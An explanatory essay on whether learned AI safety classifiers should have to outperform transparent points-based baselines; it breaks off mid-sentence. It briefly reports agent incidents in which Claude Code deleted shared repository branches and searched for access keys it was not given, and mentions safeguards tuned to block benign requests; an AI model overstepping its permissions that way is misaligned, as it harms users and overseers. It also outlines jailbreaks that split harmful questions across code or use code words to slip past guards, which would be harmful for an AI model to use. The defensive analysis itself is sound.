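# Requiring Transparent Simple Baselines Before Deploying Learned Safety Classifiers

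## What safety classifiers and simple scores are

A safety classifier is a model that labels a request, an answer or an action of an AI system as safe or unsafe. AI developers use these classifiers to decide which requests reach their main models, which answers reach the user and which commands an AI agent may run. Most are learned, meaning they get their behaviour from labelled examples or from the general training of a large language model, and nobody can write out in full why a given text received its label. Hospitals use simple scores for a comparable job. A nurse gives points for each abnormal reading, adds them up and calls a doctor when the total reaches a set number. The comparison suggests that before anyone deploys a learned safety classifier, it should have to beat a transparent baseline, which is a rule that people can read and work out by hand.

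### Where the classifier sits

Many products screen text at two points. Artificial Analysis's *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* distinguishes an input guard, which screens the request before it reaches the main model, from an output guard, which screens the answer before it reaches the user. The input guard stops attempted misuse early and saves the cost of running the main model. The output guard is meant to catch harmful answers to innocent-looking requests.

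Screening requests and answers separately misses some attacks. Attackers have scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program, or had the model answer in code words, so that the request or the answer looked harmless on its own. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a classifier for Anthropic's models that judges the answer together with the request behind it.

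Agents run commands and edit files on a user's behalf, so their actions also need guarding. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user to approve each risky command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a newer mode in which a classifier approves or blocks these commands instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment behind the change. Partway through a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers encountered one plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier did much better than the testers, but they were inattentive, and the experiment did not compare the classifier with a written rule.

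### The kinds in use

*Guard models* are language models that a developer has fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of safe and unsafe text. *Defensive M2S* (2026) calls guardrails built on language models the dominant approach to safety classification. Meta's Llama Guard, an early and much-copied example, is a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned to label both requests and answers against a list of risk categories (*ExpGuard*, 2026). Training sets have since grown, from 13,997 examples for the first Llama Guard in 2023 to 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard in 2026 (*TRACE*, 2026). Some guard models use more than two labels. Qwen3Guard, for example, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe (*Bielik Guard*, 2026). The deployer then has to decide how to handle the controversial text.

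A *probe* is far smaller. As a language model processes a text it produces, for every token (a word or piece of a word), a long list of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the simplest version. With x₁ to xₙ as the activations for n tokens and w as a list of learned weights, the score is

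s = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

The probe adds a constant, converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and flags the text if that number exceeds a threshold. This takes almost no extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Google now runs probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini.

A developer can also skip the training and give a general language model a written policy, the text to classify and an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Claude Code's action classifier is one such *prompted language model*, with more than twenty default rules about what to block. These models cost much more to run than probes, so developers combine the two. In the setup Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pair made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly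 a fiftieth of the cost, though with wide error bars.

*Written rules* involve no learning. In Claude Code, a fixed list lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading a file or searching text. Edits inside the project folder also pass without further checks, and only the remaining actions reach the classifier. In *SoK*, a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sort guardrails by technique into rule-based, model-based and LLM-based, and treat explainability as a separate dimension. This separation is sensible because a long enough rule can also be unreadable.

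### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 requests, of which 700 are harmful. The counts below are invented, but the 7% share roughly matches the share of toxic prompts in ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot requests that Artificial Analysis used in its tests.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Harmless | 465 | 8,835 | 9,300 |
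| Total | 1,025 | 8,975 | 10,000 |

*Recall*, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of harmful cases that the classifier catches, here 560 of 700, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 465 of 9,300, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 560 of 1,025, or 55%.

The *base rate* is the share of harmful cases among all cases, 7% in the table, and precision depends heavily on it. If the same classifier screens 100,000 requests of which only 100 are harmful, it catches 80 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms, so its precision drops to 1.6%. Precision measured on a test set can be badly misleading because the harmful share is usually much lower in real traffic. XSTest, another of the sets that Artificial Analysis used, has 200 unsafe prompts out of 450. The low base rate in real traffic is why developers work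 so hard to reduce false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 0.05% of all production traffic, including any harmful requests it caught. If nearly all of that traffic was harmless, the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%.

Most classifiers produce a score, and a *threshold* turns the score into a verdict. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. In Claude Code, for example, a fast first stage instructed to err towards blocking stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 dangerous ones from real sessions. A second stage, which reasons about whatever the first has flagged, cut false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. (With 52 cases, 17% is about nine actions, so the estimate is rough.) Anthropic made this trade by rewording an instruction instead of changing a numeric threshold, but the effect is the same. A developer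 can also choose to accept more false positives. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, CyberScoop reported, the company said it had deliberately tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that benign requests would sometimes trigger them.

A classifier and a baseline may thus differ only in where their thresholds are set. One way to avoid this problem is to compare their *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. If two harmful cases score 9 and 4, and three harmless ones score 6, 3 and 1, the harmful case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

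The AUC measures how well a classifier ranks cases, so it can be high even when the classifier performs poorly at the threshold used in deployment. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested the guard model WildGuard on regulatory compliance cases, which are outside the domain of its safety training. Its AUC was a respectable 0.875, but at its built-in threshold its F1, an average of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.124. Resetting the threshold with a few labelled examples raised the F1 to 0.715. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) note that some closed commercial services return no probability scores, so outsiders cannot compute measures that cover all thresholds. Other measures, such as net benefit, explicitly weight the two kinds of error against each other.

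### A score worked by hand

An additive score assigns points to each finding and adds them up, and a total at or above a threshold triggers action. One example is NEWS2, the second version of the UK health service's National Early Warning Score. Staff record six routine measurements, each worth 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, and add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. The following example applies the bands from the chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) to one feverish patient.

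| Measurement | Reading | Band | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate, per minute | 22 | 21–24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 94–95% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | air | air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure, mmHg | 105 | 101–110 | 1 |
| Pulse, per minute | 112 | 111–130 | 2 |
| Consciousness | alert | alert | 0 |
| Temperature, °C | 38.4 | 38.1–39.0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 7 |

A total of 5 triggers an urgent review, and a total of 7 triggers an emergency response. In an emergency response under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), the nurse immediately informs a senior doctor, a team with critical care skills assesses the patient, monitoring becomes continuous, and the team considers moving the patient to intensive care or a similar unit.

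None of the patient's readings earns 3 points, the score for an extreme value, so an alarm triggered only by extreme values would not have gone off. The sum picks up several moderate disturbances at once. The Royal College of Physicians (2017) notes in its report on the score that a patient can reach 12 points without a single extreme reading.

The weights came partly from data and partly from the judgement of the clinicians on the working party. In a later evaluation on 198,755 sets of observations, NEWS was better than 33 other early warning scores at identifying patients who would have a cardiac arrest, need unplanned intensive care or die within 24 hours. Those 33 were also point scores, so the evaluation does not show how NEWS compares with commercial prediction models.

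Such a rule is easy to revise when there is evidence for a change. The original version treated one extreme reading as equal to a total of 5. An analysis of a large patient dataset showed that acting on single extreme readings would increase the workload by 40% and detect only 3% more of the bad outcomes, and the College downgraded that line of the rule. Under the rule, staff concern about a patient also always overrides a reassuring total.

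### An invented score for an agent

The same construction works for an agent's commands. The score that follows is invented for illustration, and nobody has tested it. A command gets

- 3 points if it deletes files outside the agent's own folder
- 2 points if it reads credentials, such as passwords or access keys
- 2 points if it sends data to an unknown address

The system blocks any command that scores 3 points or more. An agent that reads a password file and posts the contents to an unfamiliar website scores 4. Reading the password file alone scores 2 and is allowed, since many legitimate tasks require logging in. The items resemble real incidents that Anthropic has described, in which Claude Code deleted shared branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, or searched for access keys it hadn't been given.

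Anyone who reads this score can spot some of its mistakes and add a line to fix them. For example, it blocks an agent that clears out a temporary folder elsewhere on the machine, which is usually harmless, but gives no points to an agent that overwrites a project's shared history, which can be disastrous.

Two other weaknesses are harder to fix. First, deciding whether a command "reads credentials" takes more interpretation than reading a thermometer, particularly when the agent writes a script that assembles the real command later. Second, the score does not account for what the user authorised. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, its classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to that particular action. It is unclear how a points rule would assess consent.

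### How far a person can read a baseline

Researchers use "baseline" for almost any method they compare a new one with, so it helps to rank baselines by how much of the calculation a person can follow. A short points rule ranks highest because anyone can memorise it and predict its result on a new case. A list of keywords or patterns ranks next. It may have hundreds of entries, but a person can trace every result to one entry and delete that entry.

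A word-count classifier learns a weight for each word or short phrase and adds up the weights of those that occur in the text. (A common variant, TF-IDF, gives more importance to words that are frequent in one text and rare in the others.) Like NEWS2, it is an additive score, but it has thousands of lines instead of seven, and an algorithm chose the weights. A person can inspect any one weight and still have little idea what the total will be. A prompted language model is the least transparent of these, although its plain-English instructions make it look transparent. It uses billions of learned parameters to turn those instructions into a verdict.

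Only the points rule and the pattern list are fully transparent, and many published baselines are neither. Artificial Analysis's "exploratory prompted baseline" consists of two general language models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Kramár and colleagues describe prompted Gemini models as "strong baselines". *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), which argues for classifiers that need little compute, lists six ready-made guard models as baselines, including one with seven billion parameters. These comparisons are reasonable for their purposes, but readers can't tell whether a classifier beat a transparent method unless they know what its baseline was.

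### The question, and three uses of a baseline

Should a developer have to show, before deploying a learned safety classifier, that it outperforms a transparent baseline on the same cases, and how should anyone measure the margin? The answer depends largely on whether added complexity improves accuracy, and on whether people can find the errors in a simple score when they look. Most of the long experience with such comparisons comes from medicine, where the inputs are numbers and patients are not trying to defeat the test, so it may not apply to classifiers that process language and face adversaries. A requirement would accomplish little if developers could satisfy it with a deliberately weak baseline.

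The answer also depends on what the baseline is for. It can be a requirement for deployment, so that developers don't deploy a classifier that fails to beat it. It can be a point of comparison, where the developer publishes the baseline's result beside the classifier's and leaves the judgement to others. Or it can be a check on the test data, because a test that a crude method passes almost perfectly cannot show that a sophisticated method is any good.

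Sadhu and colleagues used baselines in all three ways on their own detector, a low-compute probe meant to spot breaches of written rules such as data protection law. They set a criterion in advance for beating trivial baselines, and the detector failed to meet it. Their headline statistic was the margin over the best trivial baseline, which they committed to reporting even if it was zero or negative. They tested on eleven collections of cases, holding each one out of the calibration in turn, and the detector and a word-count classifier tied with an average AUC of 0.728. On the regulatory cases, however, the detector led by 0.783 to 0.523. They also found that a word-count model that was never given the rule could largely solve four of seven public compliance benchmarks. On DynaBench, one of the four, it reached an AUC of 0.982, against 0.784 for the detector.

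A strict gate would have blocked this detector from deployment. Its makers still recommend it for some purposes because it needs only a handful of labelled examples and takes almost no compute to run, and readers can use the published margin to decide whether it is good enough. The word-count model was hard to read, but this did not matter for the benchmark check, which only required that the model have no access to the rule. Readability matters more at a gate because a developer whose classifier fails may have to deploy the baseline instead.

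## The case for requiring a classifier to beat a transparent baseline

The idea of such a requirement predates today's safety classifiers. It comes from arguments over bail, parole, lending and medicine. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) proposed two policies for such decisions. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to using black boxes for decisions that can ruin a life. A black box here is a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or whose owner keeps its workings secret. The alternative is an interpretable model, whose designer restricts its form so that people can follow it. Interpretable models include some that nobody could work out by hand, so they are a wider class than transparent baselines.

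The stronger policy would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A company that sold a black box would be accountable if somebody produced an equally accurate transparent model, and Rudin suggests that selling it might then count as false advertising. The weaker policy would require an organisation that introduces a black box to publish the accuracy of interpretable methods, so that others can judge whether the claimed gain justifies the loss of transparency. Rudin thinks this might have a similar effect, because the organisation would have to try interpretable methods carefully or risk criticism.

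The ban allows a black box, however opaque, if it outperforms every interpretable model, so the ban's effect depends heavily on how large a difference counts as better. Rudin also concedes that applying the ban too broadly could drive companies away from problems where machine learning would benefit society.

Some years later, Rudin's written statement to the US Senate, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, made the ban both stricter and narrower. It is stricter because a developer may use a black box only if no equally accurate interpretable model "can be constructed". A developer can show that it tried and failed, but can hardly prove that nobody could succeed. The ban is also narrower, covering only tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, and only uncertain outcomes, such as whether a released prisoner will commit another crime. At a minimum, it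 would apply to bail and parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. Rudin allows exceptions for models that are 100% accurate and for cases where people can easily check the result.

In the same statement, Rudin grants that computer vision, speech recognition and language generation benefit from very complex models. A classifier that takes raw text as input therefore falls outside the rule as Rudin wrote it, and anyone who wants to extend it to safety classifiers has to justify doing so.

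Four arguments support the proposals, and one can fail without the others failing. An interpretable model may lose little or no accuracy, people can see its errors, outsiders can contest it, and a developer who has to build one learns what the data contain. Most of the evidence concerns accuracy.

### Crude weights

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors, which US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar false positive and false negative rates.

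An algorithm found the three rules by searching for the list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when doing so reduces error by at least one percentage point. The result is striking, but it compares a short learned rule with COMPAS, a long questionnaire that experts designed by hand, so it doesn't show that a short rule can match a complex learned model. Rudin supports that claim with other studies of reoffending, in which standard machine learning and interpretable methods performed about equally well.

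Psychologists had noticed decades earlier that short rules can predict well. Dawes's 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared several ways of weighting the same information. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes also tried equal weights, after rescaling the items to a common spread, and random weights. For the random weights, he and a colleague fixed only the direction in which each item counted, drew the sizes by chance, and repeated this ten thousand times. The figures below are correlations with the true outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

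| What they predicted | Human judges | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, 90 students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, 111 students in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the human judges every time, although in Oregon the judges' figure comes from only 23 of the students. Equal weights also beat regression in both groups of students. Regression weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes estimates that regression beats equal weights only once there are 15 or 20 cases per item. The Illinois study had nine cases per item. The psychiatric study had 78, and regression clearly beat equal weights there.

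Developers of guard models have far larger samples, so they should fit the weights in a score of ten or twenty items, with little reason to worry that the weights will be unstable. Dawes compared weighted sums only with people and other weighted sums, so his results don't show how they compare with complex models. His results do show that once someone has chosen the right items, the choice of weights matters much less than one would expect.

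Performance barely changes near the best set of weights, which statisticians call the flat maximum. For example, if two uncorrelated findings, X and Y, are on the same scale, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though each gives more weight to a different finding. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) gives a general version. For each item, it uses the average of that item's correlations with every item, including itself. If no weight is negative, the correlation between any weighted sum and the plain sum is at least as high as the lowest of these averages. With three items that all have correlations of 0.7 with one another, each average is (1 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3 = 0.8, so any score with non-negative weights has a correlation of at least 0.8 with the plain sum.

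This guarantee is strong for a handful of related measurements, such as a patient's pulse, temperature and breathing rate. It is nearly worthless for text, because the lower bound is only 0.001 if the items are a thousand uncorrelated words. The derivation also requires that every item counts in a known direction, and many words have no fixed direction. For example, "kill" is alarming in a threat but routine in a question about stopping a computer process.

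### Gains that may not last

Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London, extends the argument from weights to complexity in general. The first simple model of a data set captures its largest patterns, so each refinement has less left to gain. Hand tested this on ten data sets chosen at random from a larger collection. For each, he compared the error rate of linear discriminant analysis, an early method that computes a weighted sum, with the error rate from always guessing the most common class and the lowest error rate he could find in the literature. Linear discriminant analysis achieved between 85% and 100% of the reduction in error from guessing to the lowest published rate he found.

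That measure makes the simple method look better than its error rate does. On the Segmentation data set, guessing was wrong 76% of the time, the linear method 8.3% and the best method 1.4%. The linear method thus made 91% of the possible improvement but still made nearly six times as many errors as the best one. Hand reports a colleague's objection to this effect and replies that such errors affect only a small share of cases. The reply is weaker for a safety classifier. At those error rates, the simple method would make 83,000 errors in a million cases and the best method 14,000.

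Hand then argues that even a real advantage may disappear in use. He had records of 92,258 customers who took out two-year loans from a large UK bank between 1993 and 1997. He built a linear classifier and a more complex decision tree using alternate customers from the first 5,000, then applied both to later customers. The tree did better at first, but its lead had begun to fade by about the 40,000th customer because the customers had changed. The bank could not have used the tree much before then, since it had to wait two years to learn who had repaid.

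Much of that delay is peculiar to lending. An AI developer can label yesterday's requests today and retrain within days. However, attackers change their behaviour to defeat a classifier, which bank customers don't usually do. The loan data therefore support caution about small leads in general, but they can't show how long a guard model's lead lasts.

Errors in the labels are a more direct problem. If 5% of the cases in each class carry the wrong label, a model that fits the labels perfectly will estimate odds of only 9.8 to 1 for a request whose true odds of being harmful are 20 to 1. A developer who blocks everything above 10 to 1 will let that request through. Wrong labels also blur the boundary between the classes, which makes its finer details harder to estimate, and Hand advises using simpler models in such conditions. Definitions can also change. Banks often count a customer as in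 default after three months of arrears and might later switch to four. Developers likewise revise their usage policies, and a model that fits the old definition closely may have learned distinctions that no longer matter.

Other statisticians accepted part of this. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, agreed that inventors oversell new methods but pointed out that an oversold method can still be important progress. Stine, in *Comment*, had expected someone of Hand's experience to offer a richer set of cases in which complex models failed. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised in "Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress"*, added evidence for simple rules but qualified Hand's claim that small differences between classifiers mean little when nobody knows how serious each kind of error will be or how common each class will be. Holte described a way to compare classifiers under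 that uncertainty.

In *Rejoinder*, Hand conceded Friedman's example of a classifier for zip codes, since the data there are probably fairly static and the ratio of the error rates might be a sensible measure. The argument against complexity is therefore persuasive where the complex model's lead is small and conditions change, but much less so where the task is stable and the complex model makes far fewer errors than the simple one.

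### Many models that are nearly as good

Hand's evidence shows that simple models often come close, but not why. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer an explanation. They take the name from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give very different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of some kind that perform nearly as well as the best one. Let L(f) be the error of a model f on the training data, let f* be the model with the lowest error, and let θ be a small tolerance. Then f belongs to the set if

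L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

If L is the error rate and θ = 0.01, the set contains every model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best model's. Suppose each complex model has a simple neighbour that gives almost the same answers, as a deep decision tree may have a shallow one. The larger the set, the more of these simple neighbours fall inside it or very close to it. A large set therefore probably contains a simple and accurate model, even if nobody has found it yet.

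This gives developers a quick preliminary check. Semenova and colleagues argue that if several unrelated methods perform about equally well on the same data without overfitting, the set may well be large and a search for a simple model is worthwhile. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using loan data from FICO, the US credit-scoring company. Seven methods, including boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) and an eight-layer neural network, scored between 69.7% and 73.8% accuracy, each with an uncertainty of about two points. An interpretable additive model was the most accurate, and a single decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%.

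The size of the set depends partly on noise, meaning chance in the outcome itself. Two people with identical records may differ in whether they repay a loan. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace the consequences in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to another.
2. Complex models therefore do worse on new cases than on the cases used to train them.
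3. An analyst who checks for this gap responds by restricting the search to simpler models.
4. Among simpler models, a larger fraction are nearly as good as the best, so an even simpler one probably exists.

They prove parts of this and test other parts. When they randomly flipped up to a quarter of the labels in twelve data sets, the number of nearly optimal decision trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger sets of nearly optimal models is mainly experimental.

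The FICO result is less impressive than it first appears, because the data are noisy and the theory predicts that simple models will do well on noisy data. No method got more than about 74% right, and the borrowers in the data all seem to be high risks. Rudin and colleagues, however, treat the data as a hard test, because FICO chose them for a competition whose organisers did not expect accurate interpretable models to exist.

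*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) sets two conditions for the argument: there must be enough noise, and the simple models must be able to approximate the complex ones. Rudin classes vision and language as non-noisy problems, since a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, and accepts that neural networks dominate both. Judging whether a request is harmful is less noisy than assessing a loan but noisier than recognizing a chair, because people who label such requests can disagree. That disagreement supplies some noise, but it does not help a short list of words approximate a model that takes account of context, so raw text fails the second condition.

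### Whether the rivals were strong

The evidence for interpretable models is open to doubt even on tabular data. Skeptric's *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* (2020), a data-science blog post, notes that most of the research Rudin cites is her own and that it is hard to know how strong the competing models were. Interpretable models don't generally appear in open machine learning competitions, where entrants have an incentive to use whatever works. Rudin's group did not win the FICO competition, although its additive model won a separate recognition prize.

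*XNNTab* (2025) gives the doubt some support. It presents a neural network for tabular data and reports that the network was more accurate than standard interpretable models on nearly all the data sets tested and tied with logistic regression on one. But the result also counts against the doubt, because the network is itself meant to be interpretable and it matched or came close to XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees.

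Rudin's reply to such comparisons is that researchers often choose interpretable models that are too simple. Plain logistic regression has to treat risk as rising or falling steadily with age, whereas the risk of reoffending falls and then levels off. An additive model can follow that curve and still fit on a sheet of paper. Older decision-tree programs can also miss a much better tree of the same size because they build a tree one split at a time.

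Both complaints are about badly chosen comparison models, and both are reasonable. Rudin observes that journals often reject papers that report little or no gain, which encourages researchers to leave out accurate baselines or tune them poorly. Someone who wants the simple model to do better is similarly tempted to weaken the complex one. The accuracy argument therefore needs comparisons in which researchers made a serious effort with both models. Reviews of clinical prediction models are better evidence than any one laboratory's examples because they cover many research groups.

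### Where the features come from

Rudin limits the claim about accuracy to structured data with meaningful features. A feature is one item of input, and it is meaningful if it provides relevant information by itself, as age, blood pressure and the number of past offences do. A single pixel provides almost none. Words fall in between, since each has a meaning, but whether a text is dangerous usually depends on how its words combine.

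For images, Rudin proposes building the explanation into the neural network. Her example network identifies birds by comparing parts of a new picture, such as the head or throat, with typical parts selected from its training pictures, then adding up the weighted similarities. If it labels a bird a clay-colored sparrow, the user can see which parts of which training pictures led to that label. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues derived them from.

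A similar classifier for text might show the known attacks that a request most resembles. It would be interpretable in Rudin's sense, but it would not be a transparent baseline, because a neural network computes the similarities and nobody could repeat the calculation by hand. If the requirement adopted Rudin's broad definition, guard models would have to beat classifiers like this one, which may be far stronger than a points rule and would take far more work to build.

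Skeptric suggests instead using a neural network to extract features from the text and then applying readable rules to them. Medicine has long done something similar, with people extracting the features. Rudin's own leading example is 2HELPS2B, a score for the risk of seizures in critically ill patients. Neurologists first use trained judgement to identify certain patterns in measurements of the patient's brain, and the score then adds up points for what they found, so only the second step is transparent.

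Dawes thought that people should decide what to look for and a formula should combine what they find, because people are good at the first task and bad at the second. In one study he describes, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did.

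Some meaningful features of an AI agent's actions are easy to extract. A command often names the tool, file and network address it will use, and a rule can test these directly. In a conversation, a person or a model must first judge whether the user is asking for, say, instructions or history. If a language model does this, only the last step of the baseline is transparent, and an attacker who gets the model to mislabel the request defeats the whole rule. Such a hybrid may still be worth having, since a reviewer can check each extracted feature separately, but it takes more compute than a simple rule and depends on the technology it is supposed to test.

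### Reasons that don't depend on a tie

The other three arguments could justify a baseline even where the complex model is more accurate. One is that people can see what is wrong with a simple model. Rudin and colleagues report that users are rarely satisfied with the first interpretable model they get, because they notice fixable flaws. Flaws in a black box are harder to notice. Rudin cites a neural network for detecting pneumonia that had been responding to the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicates the type of machine rather than the state of the lungs. She argues that an interpretable model would have exposed this at once, though the network's makers did find the problem despite its opacity.

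The argument assumes that people who read a rule can tell a mistake from a sensible entry, and experimenters have tested this assumption. The argument also weakens as a rule grows from three lines to thousands of word weights.

Some of Rudin's examples don't transfer to AI safety. Clerks enter the data for COMPAS by hand. If they get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries. This is a good reason for courts to prefer scores with few inputs, but nobody has to enter data by hand for a guard model.

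Transparency also helps people outside the company contest decisions. COMPAS ignores how serious the current offence is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If judges could see the calculation, they could allow for the omission, and defendants could dispute the result. Users of an AI system have a similar interest in being able to dispute a classifier's decision to block legitimate work.

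Much of this benefit, however, comes from disclosure rather than simplicity. Rudin told the Senate about software that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse mixtures of DNA. After a federal judge ordered the release of its source code, concerns about its accuracy came to light, and the office eventually stopped using it. Finding those concerns did not require replacing the software with a points score. According to its documentation, COMPAS would also be interpretable if its owner published it.

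Disclosure also helps people evade the rule. Rudin answers that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, so someone who raises their credit score should have become a better borrower. That may be true of borrowers, but an attacker who rewords a request to avoid a list of forbidden phrases is no less dangerous. The argument from contestability is therefore weakest where the classifier faces deliberate misuse, unless outsiders can examine the rule without it becoming public.

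The last argument is that building the baseline can expose problems in the data. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' typed trouble tickets and electrical records dating back to the nineteenth century. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which the engineers could understand. Their comments on the regression exposed problems in the data and false assumptions about how the records had come about. Rudin reports that the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, while correcting and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. Some of the data was free text, which the team turned into meaningful features over several rounds of work.

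This argument rests on fewer assumptions than the others. The baseline does not have to beat the classifier or be deployed, and it does not even have to be readable if it exposes a weak benchmark, as the word-count model did with the compliance tests. But the developer does have to put effort into the baseline, because beating a keyword list written in an afternoon will teach them very little. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to construct a medical score by hand, adding and removing items and rounding the weights, before an algorithm helped with the task.

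## The case against making the baseline a condition of deployment

Opponents of this condition take two positions. Some would judge a classifier only by how well it performs in tests, even if a readable rule could do the same job. Others support publishing a baseline but would still let a developer deploy a classifier that only matches it. The fullest defence of the first position comes from medical ethics, where philosophers and doctors have argued for years over AI systems that nobody can explain.

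### Medicine's argument for testing over explanation

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made this argument in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications and found two camps, one following London and the other following Luciano Floridi, who wanted to make explainability a fifth principle of medical ethics. The review found no consensus and no trend towards one.

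London begins by pointing out that doctors often do not know why treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it helps. The theories doctors do have can mislead them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning, and only a series of clinical trials showed they were wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. London concludes that careful tests of whether a treatment works are often more reliable than the theory behind it.

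London then applies this to AI. A less accurate model misses more disease or sends more healthy people for needless tests, so anyone who prefers it for its simplicity has to show that patients gain something in return. Otherwise, London writes, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes this line in order to dispute it.

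London also reinterprets an example often used to argue for requiring readable models. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than average. Critics warned that a hospital that trusted the network might send asthmatics home. London replies that the predictions were accurate for the care asthmatics actually received, because hospitals usually admitted them straight to intensive care. The error would be to use a forecast of deaths under normal care to decide who needs care. A readable model does not prevent that error and may even encourage it, because people tend to mistake a plausible association for a cause. London would therefore have regulators restrict each system to the specific task it was tested on. A guard model tested on chat requests would then need new tests before it screens an agent's commands. This is a good reply, but it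 doesn't explain how the hospital would have noticed the mismatch if nobody could see how asthma affected the network's predictions.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. They criticised software that produces an explanation for each decision of a complex model, such as a heat map laid over an X-ray. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, explains that these maps show which area influenced the model but not what about that area mattered, and doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for. Error Statistics' *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) also quotes Ghassemi and her co-authors' complaint that researchers rarely test how good the explanations are. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong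 predictions harder to recognise.

Ghassemi and her co-authors would rather have developers test each system on as many different populations as possible, and show that patients do better and that marginalised groups do not bear more of the errors. They compare this with paracetamol, which doctors trust because of many randomised trials even though scientists still disagree about how it works. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi warned in a talk that seemingly transparent advice can make people overconfident, but she also called for aggressive audits that use explanations to help find a model's flaws.

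Much of this criticism does not apply to a transparent baseline, because a heat map only approximates what a model did, whereas a points rule makes its decision by adding up the points. The objection about priorities still applies. A developer has limited time before a release, and on this view should spend it testing the classifier on more languages, kinds of user and kinds of attack.

Blackman and Veerapen add a mathematical point. The classifiers that people can understand are a subset of all possible classifiers, so

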